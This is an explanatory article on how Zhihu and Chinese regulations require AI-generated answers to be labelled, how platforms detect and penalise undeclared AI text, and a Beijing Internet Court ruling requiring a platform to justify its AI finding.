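# Zhihu's rules on AI-generated answers and their labelling

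## Zhihu and China's rules on labelling AI text

Zhihu is a Chinese question-and-answer website based in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong and New York. Its appeal lies in answers from people who know the subject from work or experience. At the end of 2025 it had 953.9 million pieces of content and 80.3 million contributors, according to Zhihu's *2025 Annual Report*. Zhihu built its "Trustworthy Content Model" on its long-standing TopicRank algorithm. The model combines AI with signals from how the community interacts with a post to sort content by quality, so the site can show credible answers more often and poor ones less. The company also verifies some contributors as "honored creators", a group that grew by 29.4% in 2025, and gives professional writers tools for earning money from their work.

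Trust in those authors is a large part of what Zhihu sells. Its revenue fell by 23.6% in 2025, to 2,749 million yuan. About 56% of that came from paid membership, which relies heavily on short fiction, but the company also offers advertisers a "trusted" setting for reaching professionals, and it hopes to sell data services to AI developers on the ground that its discussions come from real people. A chatbot can write a fluent answer in seconds, in the voice of a surgeon or an engineer who does not exist. Readers often cannot tell, so a ranking that draws on their reactions can place such answers too high. People who spend an evening writing an answer then have to compete with text produced in a minute, and each fake that readers discover gives them a reason to doubt genuine answers. Zhihu does support some uses of AI, and the same annual report describes AI agents that help mid-tier contributors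 and lower the barriers to writing. The problem is machine text that passes for human work, which Chinese law addresses mainly through labels.

### The rules before 2025

In China, text, images, audio and video made by generative models are usually called AI-generated content, or AIGC. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, introduced the first general duties to label it in *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), issued with the ministries for industry and public security. These rules, known in English as the Deep Synthesis Provisions, took effect on 10 January 2023. Their definition of deep synthesis covers software that generates passages of text or answers questions, as well as faked faces and voices.

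Under Article 16, a provider must add a technical mark to content its service generates or edits, without disturbing the user, and must keep logs. Article 17 also requires a prominent label, at a reasonable place in the content, where a service might confuse or mislead the public. In the English translation held by the legal database CYRILLA, the list of such services begins with "smart dialogue, smart writing or other services that simulate a natural person". A chatbot that drafts answers fits that description well. For other services, the provider need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

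Both duties fall on the "provider", which Article 23 defines as an organisation or individual that supplies deep synthesis services. For a chatbot, that is the company behind it, not a website where somebody pastes its answer. Zhihu therefore came under Articles 16 and 17 for its own AI tools, such as Zhida, a search-and-answer product launched in 2024, but not for AI text its users brought in from elsewhere. Those users had no duty under either article to declare that text. Article 18 forbids everyone to delete, alter or hide the labels by technical means, but that wording does not clearly cover copying an answer without its label.

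In July 2023 the CAC and other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2023) described the measures as covering a wider range of generative technology.

### The Labelling Measures

The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, 2025) set duties for both websites and the people who post on them. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued the Measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. They have fourteen short articles and define two kinds of label. Users can plainly perceive an explicit label, such as the words "AI-generated" beside a text. An implicit label is stored in a file's data, where software can read it but people do not normally notice it.

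The company that generates a text has the most detailed duties. Article 4 gives it a choice of places for the explicit label:

- at the beginning of the text, at the end, or at a suitable point in the middle, as words or a general symbol;
- in the interface where the user and the chatbot interact, or around the text, as a prominent notice.

When a user copies text from a chat window, the notice in the window is not copied with it. Article 4 partly addresses this by requiring a provider that offers downloading, copying or exporting to include an explicit label in the resulting file. But the rule is written for files, so text that a user selects with a mouse and copies may well carry no label. Article 9 also lets a provider supply output without an explicit label to a user who asks for it, once the user agreement has made clear that the duty to label passes to the user. The provider must then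 keep logs, including who received the material, for at least six months.

Article 5 requires an implicit label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information embedded in the file header. The label must state that the content is AI-generated and give the provider's name or code and a content number. This does little for prose, because a chatbot's sentences do not have to contain a hidden signal that would survive being pasted into another site. In the questions and answers published with the Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it had not made implicit labels inside text compulsory because they remained technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

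Under Article 10, anyone who publishes AI-generated content through a content-spreading service must declare it on their own initiative and label it with the function that the service provides. The Chinese text mentions only publishing, so the duty also covers someone who posts an answer that a friend's chatbot wrote. An English translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to users who "publish and generate" such content, which wrongly implies that the duty falls only on people who do both. Article 10 also bars everyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools for doing so.

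The Measures set no penalties of their own; Article 13 leaves violations to the competent authorities under other laws. They also do not specify how much AI help makes a person's answer AI-generated content. Platforms must remind users to declare whether a post *contains* such content, which suggests that one generated passage in a longer answer is enough. It is much less clear whether a human draft polished by a chatbot also counts, and platforms have to decide this in their own rules, as Zhihu has tried to do in its declaration rule.

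### What a platform must check

Article 6 applies to services that spread content, which includes Zhihu because it hosts its users' answers. It sets out a sequence of checks, and the notice to readers becomes more tentative as the evidence of AI generation gets weaker.

The platform first checks the file's metadata. If it finds an implicit label that clearly marks the content as generated, it must tell the public, in a prominent notice around the post, that the content *is* AI-generated (属于).

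If the metadata holds no such label but the user has declared AI use, the platform must again add a prominent notice, this time that the content *may be* (可能) AI-generated. The wording is odd, since the user is normally the one person who knows whether AI was used.

If content has no implicit label or declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or "other traces" of generation, the platform must treat it as suspected AI-generated content. It must also give readers a prominent notice that the content is suspected (疑似) to be AI-generated.

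After any of these findings, the platform must also add the finding, its own name or code, and a content number to the file's metadata. Whatever it finds, it must provide a labelling function and remind users to declare AI-generated content.

The sequence suits a video or an image better than an answer on Zhihu. Text pasted into an editing box has no file header, so the metadata check will normally find nothing, and labelling depends almost entirely on the poster's honesty or the platform's ability to detect machine-written text. Detection is sometimes easy because a careless poster has left in the chatbot's own "AI-generated" line. Otherwise the platform has to look for "other traces", which the Measures do not define. The Measures also set no accuracy standard for detection, do not specify how thoroughly a platform must check, and provide no route of appeal for an author whose own writing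 gets a "suspected" notice. The closest protection is a clause in Article 10 against harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling, but it is uncertain whether this covers a good-faith detection error.

Article 6 also imposes only a duty to inform. It does not require a platform to delete undeclared AI text, rank it lower or suspend its author. A platform that takes any of these steps over an otherwise lawful answer is relying on its own rules or another law.

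### The national standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), a compulsory national standard numbered GB 45438-2025, sets out the details of the labels. It took effect on the same day as the Measures. Text can be labelled with written words or a small corner mark. Written words must include "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", together with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesised) or both, as in the standard's example, "AI生成". A corner mark need only contain "AI". Either label must appear at the start of the text, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, in a legible typeface and colour. The standard sets no minimum size for labels on text, but the height of lettering on a picture must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side.

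An interface label must contain the same two elements as a written one and stay on display, either near the content or in a suitable place on the screen, such as the top or bottom. This is the standard's closest description of a notice beside an online answer.

The standard prescribes a metadata field named "AIGC", whose label is 1 for content that is AI-generated, 2 for content that may be, and 3 for content suspected to be. Other entries identify the service that made the content and the platform that spread it, so that an investigator can trace a file back through both. Digital watermarks are optional. The standard gives worked examples of metadata for image, audio and video files, but not for text.

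### Enforcement in 2026

The duties changed little in 2026, but the CAC began to enforce them in public. On 12 February it released a set of cases about content without the compulsory labels (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*, 2026). Platforms had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). The violations included invented stories, fabricated incidents and impersonation of public figures, so many of these accounts had done something worse than omit a label. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, described this as the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became compulsory, and listed Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat among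 the platforms concerned.

In April the CAC turned to companies. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported official inquiries, orders to correct violations and warnings against three services, and penalties for the individuals responsible. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) named the services as the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. All three are tools for making content rather than sites that depend on users' written answers.

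The largest figure came at the start of May, when the CAC said that more than 98,000 accounts had received penalties for three failings: not labelling AI content, not citing sources for news and public affairs, and not disclosing that a scene was fictional or staged. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026), which summarises the statement, gives no separate number for AI. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the accounts punished for missing AI labels in that action, and the true number could be a good deal lower. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor with a machine-written summary, is misleading because it has all 98,000 accounts removed for unlabelled AI material, when the total covers all three failings and a penalty need not mean removal.

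A campaign for compulsory labels on short videos was also under way through June 2026. Yicai Global (2026) reported on 12 May that regulators had told 12 major platforms in March to test and improve their labelling tools, and that the CAC had taken down more than 520,000 videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts since January. Xinhua's *短视频内容标注不规范 中央网信办从严处置一批账号* (2026) reported that by 10 July, after about two months of further work, platforms had removed another 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. These rules are not about AI text, and the published cases concern people who passed off staged scenes as real, such as a delivery rider supposedly working with a small child in tow. The totals may also overlap with those from the other actions, so adding them up could count some cases twice.

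In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a wide campaign against misuse of AI, including poor labelling of AI content. The CAC's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026) reported that the first phase led to action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and the removal of over 6 million items. These figures also cover unregistered models and the poisoning of training data, with no separate count for labelling. The second phase shifted towards harmful content. Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) listed its main concerns as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, and reported action against more than 49,000 accounts by 2 September. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) also reports action against 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps.

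Zhihu is not named in any of these actions. The July notice on the first phase of the AI campaign names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, but for their efforts to comply. The attention to video is understandable, since Xinhua counted more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in China in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before. Still, Zhihu's absence from the lists is weak evidence that it complies. The fuller version of the short-video notice, in Yicai's *短视频内容标注不规范 一批账号和平台被处置* (2026), mentions that local regulators also summoned some small and medium-sized platforms, but does not name them.

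## What Zhihu asks of people who post AI-assisted answers

Zhihu lets people write with AI but requires them to tag any post that uses AI-generated content. It states this rule in its *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, a yearly document that Hong Kong's listing rules require. Zhihu describes AI there as "a tool to assist creation rather than a source to replace thinking". It also tries to limit low-quality AI text, and mentions no exception for tagged posts. Zhihu set out this demand for quality in its reports a year before it mentioned a duty to tag.

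### How the rule developed

In 2023 Zhihu was mostly promoting AI to its writers. Its *2023 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* presents the company's own language model, Zhihaitu AI, and "Intelligent Title", a feature that suggests titles for short posts while people write them. The report's pages on community governance contain no rule about AI text. The closest measure is "Content Source", a tool that requires authors to give the source of their information and the time and place of an event. This helps against rumours but does not tell readers whether a person wrote the text. Zhihu may still have had a rule on AI text that year, since a yearly report can leave out a notice.

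Two video platforms told their users to label AI-generated content about two years before the Labelling Measures took effect. On 9 May 2023 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, told creators, live streamers, ordinary users and advertisers to mark such content with a label that the platform provided. It also made publishers responsible for any consequences of their videos, according to Yicai Global's *China's TikTok Asks Content Creators to Be Honest About Using AI* (2023). Bilibili's rule began on 20 September, according to TechNode's *Bilibili requires users to tag AI-generated content* (2023), a few days after Douyin had introduced further similar rules. Bilibili allowed only one tag per video at the time, so it gave the AI tag priority over others such as "risky behavior" and "personal opinion".

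Zhihu's first documented rules on AI-generated content date from 2024. Its *2024 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* says the company added requirements to its community rules, targeting accounts that misused AI to write, posted generated or patched-together material in bulk, or published low-quality AI text. Zhihu also launched a "Content Tagging" feature that year "to prevent users from being misled by incorrect information", and penalised repeat offenders according to the severity of their violations. The report does not say that users had to apply the tag, so someone who posted a single good chatbot answer without one may not have broken any rule.

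The report for 2025 is stricter. In it, Zhihu wrote that it required users to tag any content that uses AIGC, and it added the Labelling Measures to the list of laws it follows. It gave no date for the new requirement. The Measures probably prompted it, but Zhihu could have made tagging compulsory some months before they took effect on 1 September. Before the Measures, Zhihu had documented only a ban on flooding the site with poor AI text and a tool for people who wanted to disclose their use of AI.

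The same report names a "Community Announcement on Governing Non-compliant Content Creation via Misuse of AIGC" but does not give its date or terms. The title suggests that abuse was still the main concern. Zhihu also described warnings and other action against accounts that rely too heavily on generative tools for low-quality output, but it did not define "low-quality". To slow down automated posting, Zhihu cut a limit on posts by registered accounts from 50 to 20, a measure that does not require judging who wrote a text. The report does not give the period the limit covers.

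### Making the declaration

A poster declares AI use through Zhihu's tagging feature. The English report for 2024 calls it "Content Tagging" and the one for 2025 calls it "Content Labeling", which are probably two translations of one name. Both reports also list a "Creation Declaration" feature among the tools against false information, but they do not explain how it relates to the AI tag or where a poster finds either feature in the editor.

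These reports do not include the wording of Zhihu's AI tag. Going by the law, readers should see a prominent notice that the content may be AI-generated. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026), a trial registered at Hunan University, is meant to examine how such notices affect the spread of knowledge.

Zhihu can also add a notice without the author's agreement, and in some cases the Measures require it to. In 环球网's *@内容创作者 明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”*, Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University, argued that authors whose posts are marked only as suspected AI content should have an easy way to object and should not face severe penalties. Text pasted into Zhihu without a declaration will normally fall into this group. Zhihu's reports describe blocked posts, warnings and penalties, but they don't mention a "suspected" notice.

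A platform that punishes an untagged answer usually relies on its agreement with the user. 北京互联网法院's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026) describes a case in which a platform hid a user's answer and muted the user for a day, saying the answer contained unlabelled AI content. The Beijing Internet Court accepted that the platform could check and act on such content under its contract, but required it to have reasonable grounds. The platform had not explained its finding, so the court ordered it to unhide the answer and delete the record of the violation. The court did not name the platform, and its summary does not link the case to Zhihu, but the reasoning would fit Zhihu because it also polices posts under a user agreement.

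### Translation, polishing and other light help

The 2025 wording covers "any content utilizing AIGC". It sets no minimum amount and makes no exception for light help, so authors have to judge many ordinary cases themselves.

Someone who asks a chatbot for background and then writes the answer unaided has probably posted no AI-generated content. Using a chatbot to fix a typo is hardly a reason for a tag either. Polishing is harder to classify, because a chatbot asked to improve a paragraph often replaces most of its sentences. On a literal reading of the rule, the author should then use the tag, even if every fact and opinion is their own. Translation is harder still, because when an engineer drafts an answer in English and has a model translate it into Chinese, the model chooses every word that readers see, even though the engineer did all the thinking.

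Zhihu's principle that AI should assist thinking and not replace it covers what people may do, not what they must disclose, so it does not settle these cases. The engineer's translation is surely the sort of assistance Zhihu has in mind, and it probably still needs a tag. The reports mention no separate tags for different degrees of help. If there is only one tag, readers see the same label on the engineer's answer as on one copied whole from a chatbot, which gives careful authors a reason not to disclose small amounts of help.

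Web-novel sites have run into the same difficulty. 吕 (2026), in *唐家三少呼吁加强AI网文治理，想落地却不易*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, found that the sites broadly agree that authors may use AI to look things up and correct typing errors, but may not have it generate the full text. Much between these two is unsettled, and the sites have no common answer on whether an AI outline counts or how much of an AI draft a person must rewrite. Even when one author on Qidian, a large web-novel site, used AI only to look up military equipment and historical events, the platform objected that the text had too much related material. These rules govern which books a site will accept, so they can't be applied directly to Zhihu's tag, but they suggest that a more detailed rule would not be easy to write.

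Zhihu's own writing tools make it less clear which posts need a tag. If "Intelligent Title" supplies a post's title, the post literally uses AI-generated content. Zhihu probably doesn't want a tag for that, but its reports do not exempt text from its own tools.

### What happens to a pasted answer

Suppose a user who has never laid a tile wants to answer a question about why a new tiled floor sounds hollow. A chatbot writes a six-paragraph answer that begins "In my fifteen years as a tiler", followed by the label "AI-generated", which Chinese law requires the chatbot's provider to include. The user pastes the answer into Zhihu without the label.

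吕 contrasted text with video, which is shared as a single file that keeps its label. Text is easy to copy, cut and rewrite, and it can lose both kinds of label. A reader can delete the "AI-generated" note at the end, and copying text out of a Word or TXT document leaves the metadata behind. The novelist Zhang Wei, who writes as Tang Jia San Shao, had just called for text labels that draw on the experience with video. It is hard to see how that would work for pasted text, which has no file to carry the label.

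What readers see next depends largely on whether the user applies the tag. If the user does, Zhihu has a declaration to act on and must add its notice. Readers then learn that AI may have written the answer, but not that the fifteen years of tiling never happened. They could reasonably take the post for a real tiler's account that a chatbot had tidied up. Honest tagging alone therefore leaves a serious gap for a site that relies on first-hand experience.

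If the user skips the tag but copies the "AI-generated" line along with the answer, Zhihu should find the line and treat the answer as suspected AI content. If the user removes the line, Zhihu has to rely on detection. Zhihu wrote that software screens all content before publication and that human reviewers re-examine posts it flags as high-risk. Its examples of what this screening looks for were pornography, violence and politically sensitive expressions, none of which is likely in an answer about floor tiles. For AI text, the company described a system that tracks each user's posts and comments to find low-quality generated material. This system has a lot of evidence to use when an account posts twenty such answers in an afternoon, but very little when an account with a normal history posts one plausible answer. That answer will probably appear under the user's name with no notice.

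### Zhihu's own AI answers

Zhihu also produces AI text itself. In April 2023 it released Zhihaitu AI, a model it had trained with the Beijing company ModelBest. Pandaily's *Online Q&A Platform Zhihu Releases Large-scale Model* reported that the model would revive answer summaries, a feature from ten years earlier in which users condensed answers by hand until the volume of content made this impractical. On 27 May Zhihu began an internal test of "search aggregation", which used AI to combine material from users' answers, according to TechNode's *Zhihu tests AI research feature on its Q&A service* (2023). "Discovery·AI Search" followed in March 2024. *Zhihu makes a big move in AI* (Liu, 2024) described a demonstration in which it answered questions about both recent technology and older knowledge, and handled follow-up questions.

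Zhihu released Zhida in June 2024 and renamed it AI Kanshan in August 2026. Jiang reported in *China's Quora-like Zhihu unveils AI-powered search-and-answer feature* that the feature searched Zhihu's archive, summarised the results and generated answers. Zhihu has the duties of a generating service for this text, so it must add the explicit label itself rather than wait for a user to declare it.

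Zhihu has published much more about Zhida's sources than about its AI label. At launch, each reply had a summary and a detailed answer, with a list of sources at the top linking to the relevant Zhihu pages (TechNode, *China's Zhihu introduces AI tool to respond to users' questions*, 2024). From October 2024, Zhida could also draw on a collection of over 50 million documents in Chinese and English. A 2025 redesign tied the source cards more closely to the results and displayed authors' professional backgrounds prominently. Users could also type "@" to ask questions about one contributor's collected work. Zhihu wrote that the redesign had significantly reduced hallucinations (false statements made up by a model), but gave no figure.

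A source card shows readers whose work the model drew on and lets them check it, but only an AI label shows that the author on the card did not write the sentences they are reading. Careful readers need both, particularly when a doctor's name and credentials appear beside a summary the doctor has never seen.

In the 2024 report, Zhihu's chief executive, Zhou Yuan, wrote that Zhida's responses were directly traceable to their original human creators. That is true only if a human wrote the source. If Zhida retrieved the undeclared answer about the hollow floor, its source card would credit a tiler who does not exist, and the link would take readers checking the claim to more chatbot text.

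On 27 November 2026, Zhihu announced that the chatbot DeepSeek would be able to search its questions, answers, articles and trending topics. When DeepSeek uses a Zhihu post in a reply, users can see Zhihu's name, the post's title, a summary and information about the author, and can open the original with one click. 凤凰网's *知乎与DeepSeek达成内容合作* (2026) does not list an AI tag among these details. If DeepSeek does not show one, readers would have to open the original post to learn that its author had declared using AI.

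## How undisclosed AI answers are detected, punished and contested

Zhihu looks for AI text using software, staff and user reports, and it both blocks posts and punishes accounts. On an average day in 2025, it blocked 16,000 non-compliant AI items and penalised 300 users, according to its 2025 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. The report does not estimate how many of those items were written by people. Authors who dispute a finding that their text is AI-generated can sue a platform, as a user did in the Beijing Internet Court case.

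### From a flagged post to a muted account

Zhihu's staff re-examine high-risk posts before publication, partly to reduce wrong flags from its software. After publication, inspectors periodically scan the whole site and check by hand for complex or well-hidden violations. Zhihu uses the results to recalibrate the software. Zhihu's 2024 report described continued upgrades to the coverage and accuracy of its models for recognising AI text, but gave no accuracy figure. The figures of about 90% in the report for 2025 apply instead to reviewing advertisements and identifying people who inflate a post's popularity for money.

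Users can report a post, choose a reason from a list and follow the progress of the review. If Zhihu confirms the violation, it studies the case and adjusts its review rules. A disputed answer can also go to "Public Arbitrators", users who read it independently and vote "Violation", "No Violation" or "Abstain". The majority decides whether Zhihu removes the answer or penalises its author. An earlier form of this system, with users as "jurors", appears in Zhihu's 2023 report. Zhihu does not specify whether arbitrators rule on suspected AI text. They would have difficulty doing so, because AI authorship, unlike abuse, is often not apparent to a reader.

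Zhihu can penalise both the post and the account. Besides blocking posts and issuing warnings, it muted accounts in 2024, which stops their owners from posting. Its reports describe bans for extremely high-risk accounts, such as automated ones, but not for AI text alone. A bot that posts chatbot answers could therefore be banned because it is automated. Zhihu does not state in these reports how many violations lead to a mute or how long a mute lasts.

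An author who objects can contact customer service or start a dispute review. The reports describe no separate appeal against a finding of AI use and give no figures for appeals or reversals.

### What Zhihu's figures count

Zhihu's ESG reports contain three figures on AI content, and no two of them measure the same thing.

| Year | What Zhihu counted | Figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
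| 2023 | Nothing on AI text in the pages on community governance | None | Posts and accounts |
| 2024 | Accounts muted after verified AI violations, whole year | Over 5,000 | Number of posts |
| 2025 | Non-compliant AI content blocked, daily average | 16,000 | Share that was undeclared, and share blocked in error |
| 2025 | Non-compliant users penalised, daily average | 300 | Type of penalty |

Enforcement appears to have grown a great deal between 2024 and 2025, from about 14 mutes a day (5,000 a year) to 300 penalties a day. Some of the increase is probably real, since Zhihu made tagging compulsory and chatbots became more common. But the 2025 figure may include warnings, which are much milder than mutes, and may count one user several times if Zhihu penalised them on several days.

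The average of 16,000 blocked items a day is also hard to interpret. It may include comments as well as posts, since Zhihu's system tracks both. At that rate, Zhihu would have blocked about 5.8 million AI items over the year, yet the same table lists only 2.657 million items of illegal and non-compliant content for all of 2025. Either Zhihu counts AI items separately, or the daily average covers only part of the year.

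Zhihu blocked about 53 items for every user it penalised. A few accounts may have posted in bulk, or Zhihu may often block a post without penalising the account. None of the figures separates undeclared AI text from text that Zhihu considered poor, so they don't measure how well Zhihu enforces the duty to declare.

Toutiao, a news aggregator owned by ByteDance, removed more than 2.6 million pieces of low-quality AI content in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside*. That is about 7,100 a day, less than half of Zhihu's figure. But each company decides what to count, so the difference doesn't show which site has more AI text.

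### How a detector reaches a verdict

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the wording, and sometimes from account behaviour, whether a machine wrote a text. One common method measures how predictable the wording is. A language model goes through the text and calculates, for each word, how probable that word was given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, while people more often choose words that the model rates as unlikely. A measure called perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for a text of N words:

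perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | preceding words) )

Perplexity is 5 if the model gives each word that appears in the text a one-in-five chance, and 50 if it gives each a one-in-fifty chance. The detector's developers choose a cut-off, and the software flags any text with a lower perplexity.

Another method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, on many examples of known human and machine writing. The classifier learns differences between the two, such as stock phrases or very even sentence lengths, and uses them to score each new text. In these reports, Zhihu mentions recognition models and the tracking of users' posting records but does not describe its method further.

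Both methods measure how closely a text resembles machine writing, so they can wrongly flag people who write that way. A careful answer with standard phrasing and a tidy structure can look very predictable. Short answers are especially hard to judge because one or two common phrases can change the score considerably. The methods can also miss AI-written answers. A user can ask a chatbot for a casual style or rewrite a few sentences, and a classifier trained on last year's chatbots may not recognize the style of newer ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

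吕's article for Yicai reported two cases in which detectors marked human-written text as AI-generated. An author tested their own web novel from 2016, years before chatbots could write such fiction, and the detector rated it 90% AI-generated. Another detector gave "Lotus Pond by Moonlight", a famous 1927 essay by Zhu Ziqing, an AI score of 62.88%. The essay's fame may explain its score, since language models have probably processed it many times in training, which would make its wording highly predictable to them.

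These two anecdotes about unnamed detectors don't establish an error rate for detectors in general or for Zhihu's. 吕 also found that web-novel platforms accept that a detector can only give a warning, not serve as the sole basis for a penalty.

Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many human authors if most of the texts it checks are human-written. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 200 are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human answers. It therefore flags 180 AI answers and 40 human ones, so about 18% of its flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were AI-written, the same detector would flag 18 AI answers and 49 human ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

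Human review is supposed to catch these errors before anyone is punished, but a reviewer who sees only the answer is judging the same text as the software and may be inclined to agree with its flag. Reviewers can do better if they also see how quickly the account posts or whether its other answers contradict each other.

### The Tang case

The Beijing Internet Court case began when a user surnamed Tang posted a little over 200 characters of advice. Tang wrote that a casual job would not earn much but could offer a new perspective, and that anyone who wanted to drive should learn during a free holiday, since working life leaves few long stretches of time. The platform took the post for unlabelled AI content, hid it and muted Tang for a day.

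Tang denied using AI and appealed to the platform without success. Tang then sued for breach of contract, asking the court to cancel the penalties and have the record of the violation deleted. The company replied that software had identified the text as AI-generated and that a human reviewer had confirmed the finding. According to the court's November 2026 summary, the company refused to explain how the system worked, saying this involved technical secrets and the logic of its algorithm.

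The fullest account of Tang's case is in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the Beijing Internet Court's collection of AI cases it considers instructive. The court accepted much of the platform's position. It held that good faith requires users to label AI-generated work honestly when they post it. The platform's community notice required such labels and allowed limits on the circulation of undeclared AI content. Because the notice was part of the platform's agreement with users, the court found that the company had a right to check Tang's post and act on it.

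The dispute then depended on who had to prove what. The court wrote that a user should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts or source files. Tang had none, because people type short answers like this straight into the website, and the court considered it unreasonable to ask for any. Because the company controlled the detection software and decided what its results meant, it had to give reasonable evidence or an explanation.

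The company submitted the algorithm's official filing information, but the court could not establish that this was relevant to the dispute. The human reviewer accepted a text as human-written only if it showed very obvious human emotion, and the court found that this standard had no scientific basis and was not very convincing. It is also a poor test for practical advice, since a person can explain when to take driving lessons without showing emotion, and a chatbot can add emotion on request.

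The court held that the company had acted without a factual basis and breached its contract, and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the record. The company lost because it could not justify its finding, but the court did not find that Tang had written the post unaided.

Neither of the court's accounts dates the judgment. The collection, dated 10 September 2025, records that the company appealed and then withdrew the appeal, which left the judgment in force. The ruling is therefore at least 14 months older than the press coverage of November 2026, when the court publicised it again. Tang's post almost certainly predates 1 September 2025, when the Labelling Measures took effect, so the case is about the platform's own rule and contract. The court called the post an "answer", but neither its accounts nor the press reports name the platform.

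### What the ruling asks of platforms

A platform can still use a detector and penalise people who do not declare AI text, but it has to be able to give reasons for its finding about the particular post. The court added in its later summary that a platform should explain, in terms users can understand, how the algorithm works and what they can do about a wrong result. The platform cannot refuse simply by claiming commercial secrecy.

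The court asked for a "moderate" explanation but did not define it. Platforms probably do not have to publish the detector's source code, since that would help people evade it and most users would learn little from it. A score alone is unlikely to be enough, because it only repeats the finding as a number. Stronger evidence would include a chatbot's "AI-generated" line left in the text, or a record of twenty long answers posted within an hour. If a platform has only the wording of one short answer, a notice that the text is *suspected* to be AI-generated would be easier to defend than a mute, although the ruling does not settle whether such a notice also needs an explanation.

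The court excused Tang from producing drafts, which it described as the normal evidence of human authorship, because the post was short and spontaneous. Someone who publishes a 10,000-character essay on Zhihu might therefore have to show earlier versions. The judgment comes from a court of first instance and does not bind other Chinese courts, though its selection as an instructive case gives it some influence.

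In CCTV News' *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, recommended that platforms consult the public on rule changes, explain each penalty, and offer a convenient appeal with a prompt review. Zhao also advised that penalties should begin with warnings and increase only for more serious violations, and that platforms should keep warning records and other evidence because they will have to produce them if a user sues. These recommendations are not part of the order in Tang's case, but a platform that followed them would be much better prepared for a similar claim.

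The Labelling Measures do little to help a wrongly accused author. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law article, lists the lack of rules on remedies among the Measures' defects and calls for clear principles for handling wrong labels. For now, users have to rely on their contract with the platform, as Tang did.

More people are taking platforms to court over penalties of all kinds. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”* (费, 2026), a China National Radio report, gives the Beijing Internet Court's figures for disputes over how platforms enforce their rules: 311 cases accepted in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of these cases probably do not involve AI text, since the main areas are online shopping, live streaming and local services. Zhao applied the same reasoning to an online marketplace that had charged a merchant based on its own quality-ranking model but could not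 explain how the model's output led to the charge.

### Xiaohongshu's move from labels to misuse

Xiaohongshu, a social app for sharing travel, shopping and other everyday experiences, has published a more detailed breakdown of AI violations than Zhihu has. It released its figures for 2026 on 27 November, and 中国宁波网 reported them in *小红书披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置 配合警方抓捕犯罪团伙6人*. The app calls its posts "notes".

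| Type of misuse | Notes acted against in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|
| Using AI to impersonate celebrities | 107,000 |
| Using AI to invent experiences | 38,000 |
| Using AI to create false personas | 36,000 |
| Using AI to flood the app with posts | 11,000 |

In April Xiaohongshu said its policy was to encourage genuine creative work with AI, require labels and act against abuse. Liu Xing, its head of AI governance, said the emphasis moved in the second half of the year from requiring labels to judging whether someone had misused AI. Liu said a label gives readers information they are entitled to but does not excuse an invented experience or a false identity, so the imaginary tiler with fifteen years' experience would break the rules even with an AI tag. Zhihu's reports describe no equivalent category, although its general rules against false information might cover such a case.

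Xiaohongshu's reviewers now also consider the account and its links to other accounts, because each note may look harmless on its own. One operator may run dozens of accounts, or more than a hundred, that post similar material on a fixed schedule and send readers to one another. Reviewers look for machine-like timing, near-identical content and a pattern of avoiding required declarations. Zhihu also tracks users' posting records but has disclosed much less about what it looks for. Evidence from account behaviour is also easier to explain to a user than a score based on wording, which matters after the Tang ruling.

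The four categories total 192,000 notes, or roughly 580 a day, a small fraction of Zhihu's 16,000. This difference does not show that Zhihu has more misuse, because Xiaohongshu's figures cover only specific kinds, while Zhihu's may include any AI text that breaks its rules. Xiaohongshu's breakdown at least shows what its users did wrong, but it does not include counts of missing labels, successful appeals or human-written notes that the company acted against by mistake.

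## The dispute over whether AI text is degrading Zhihu

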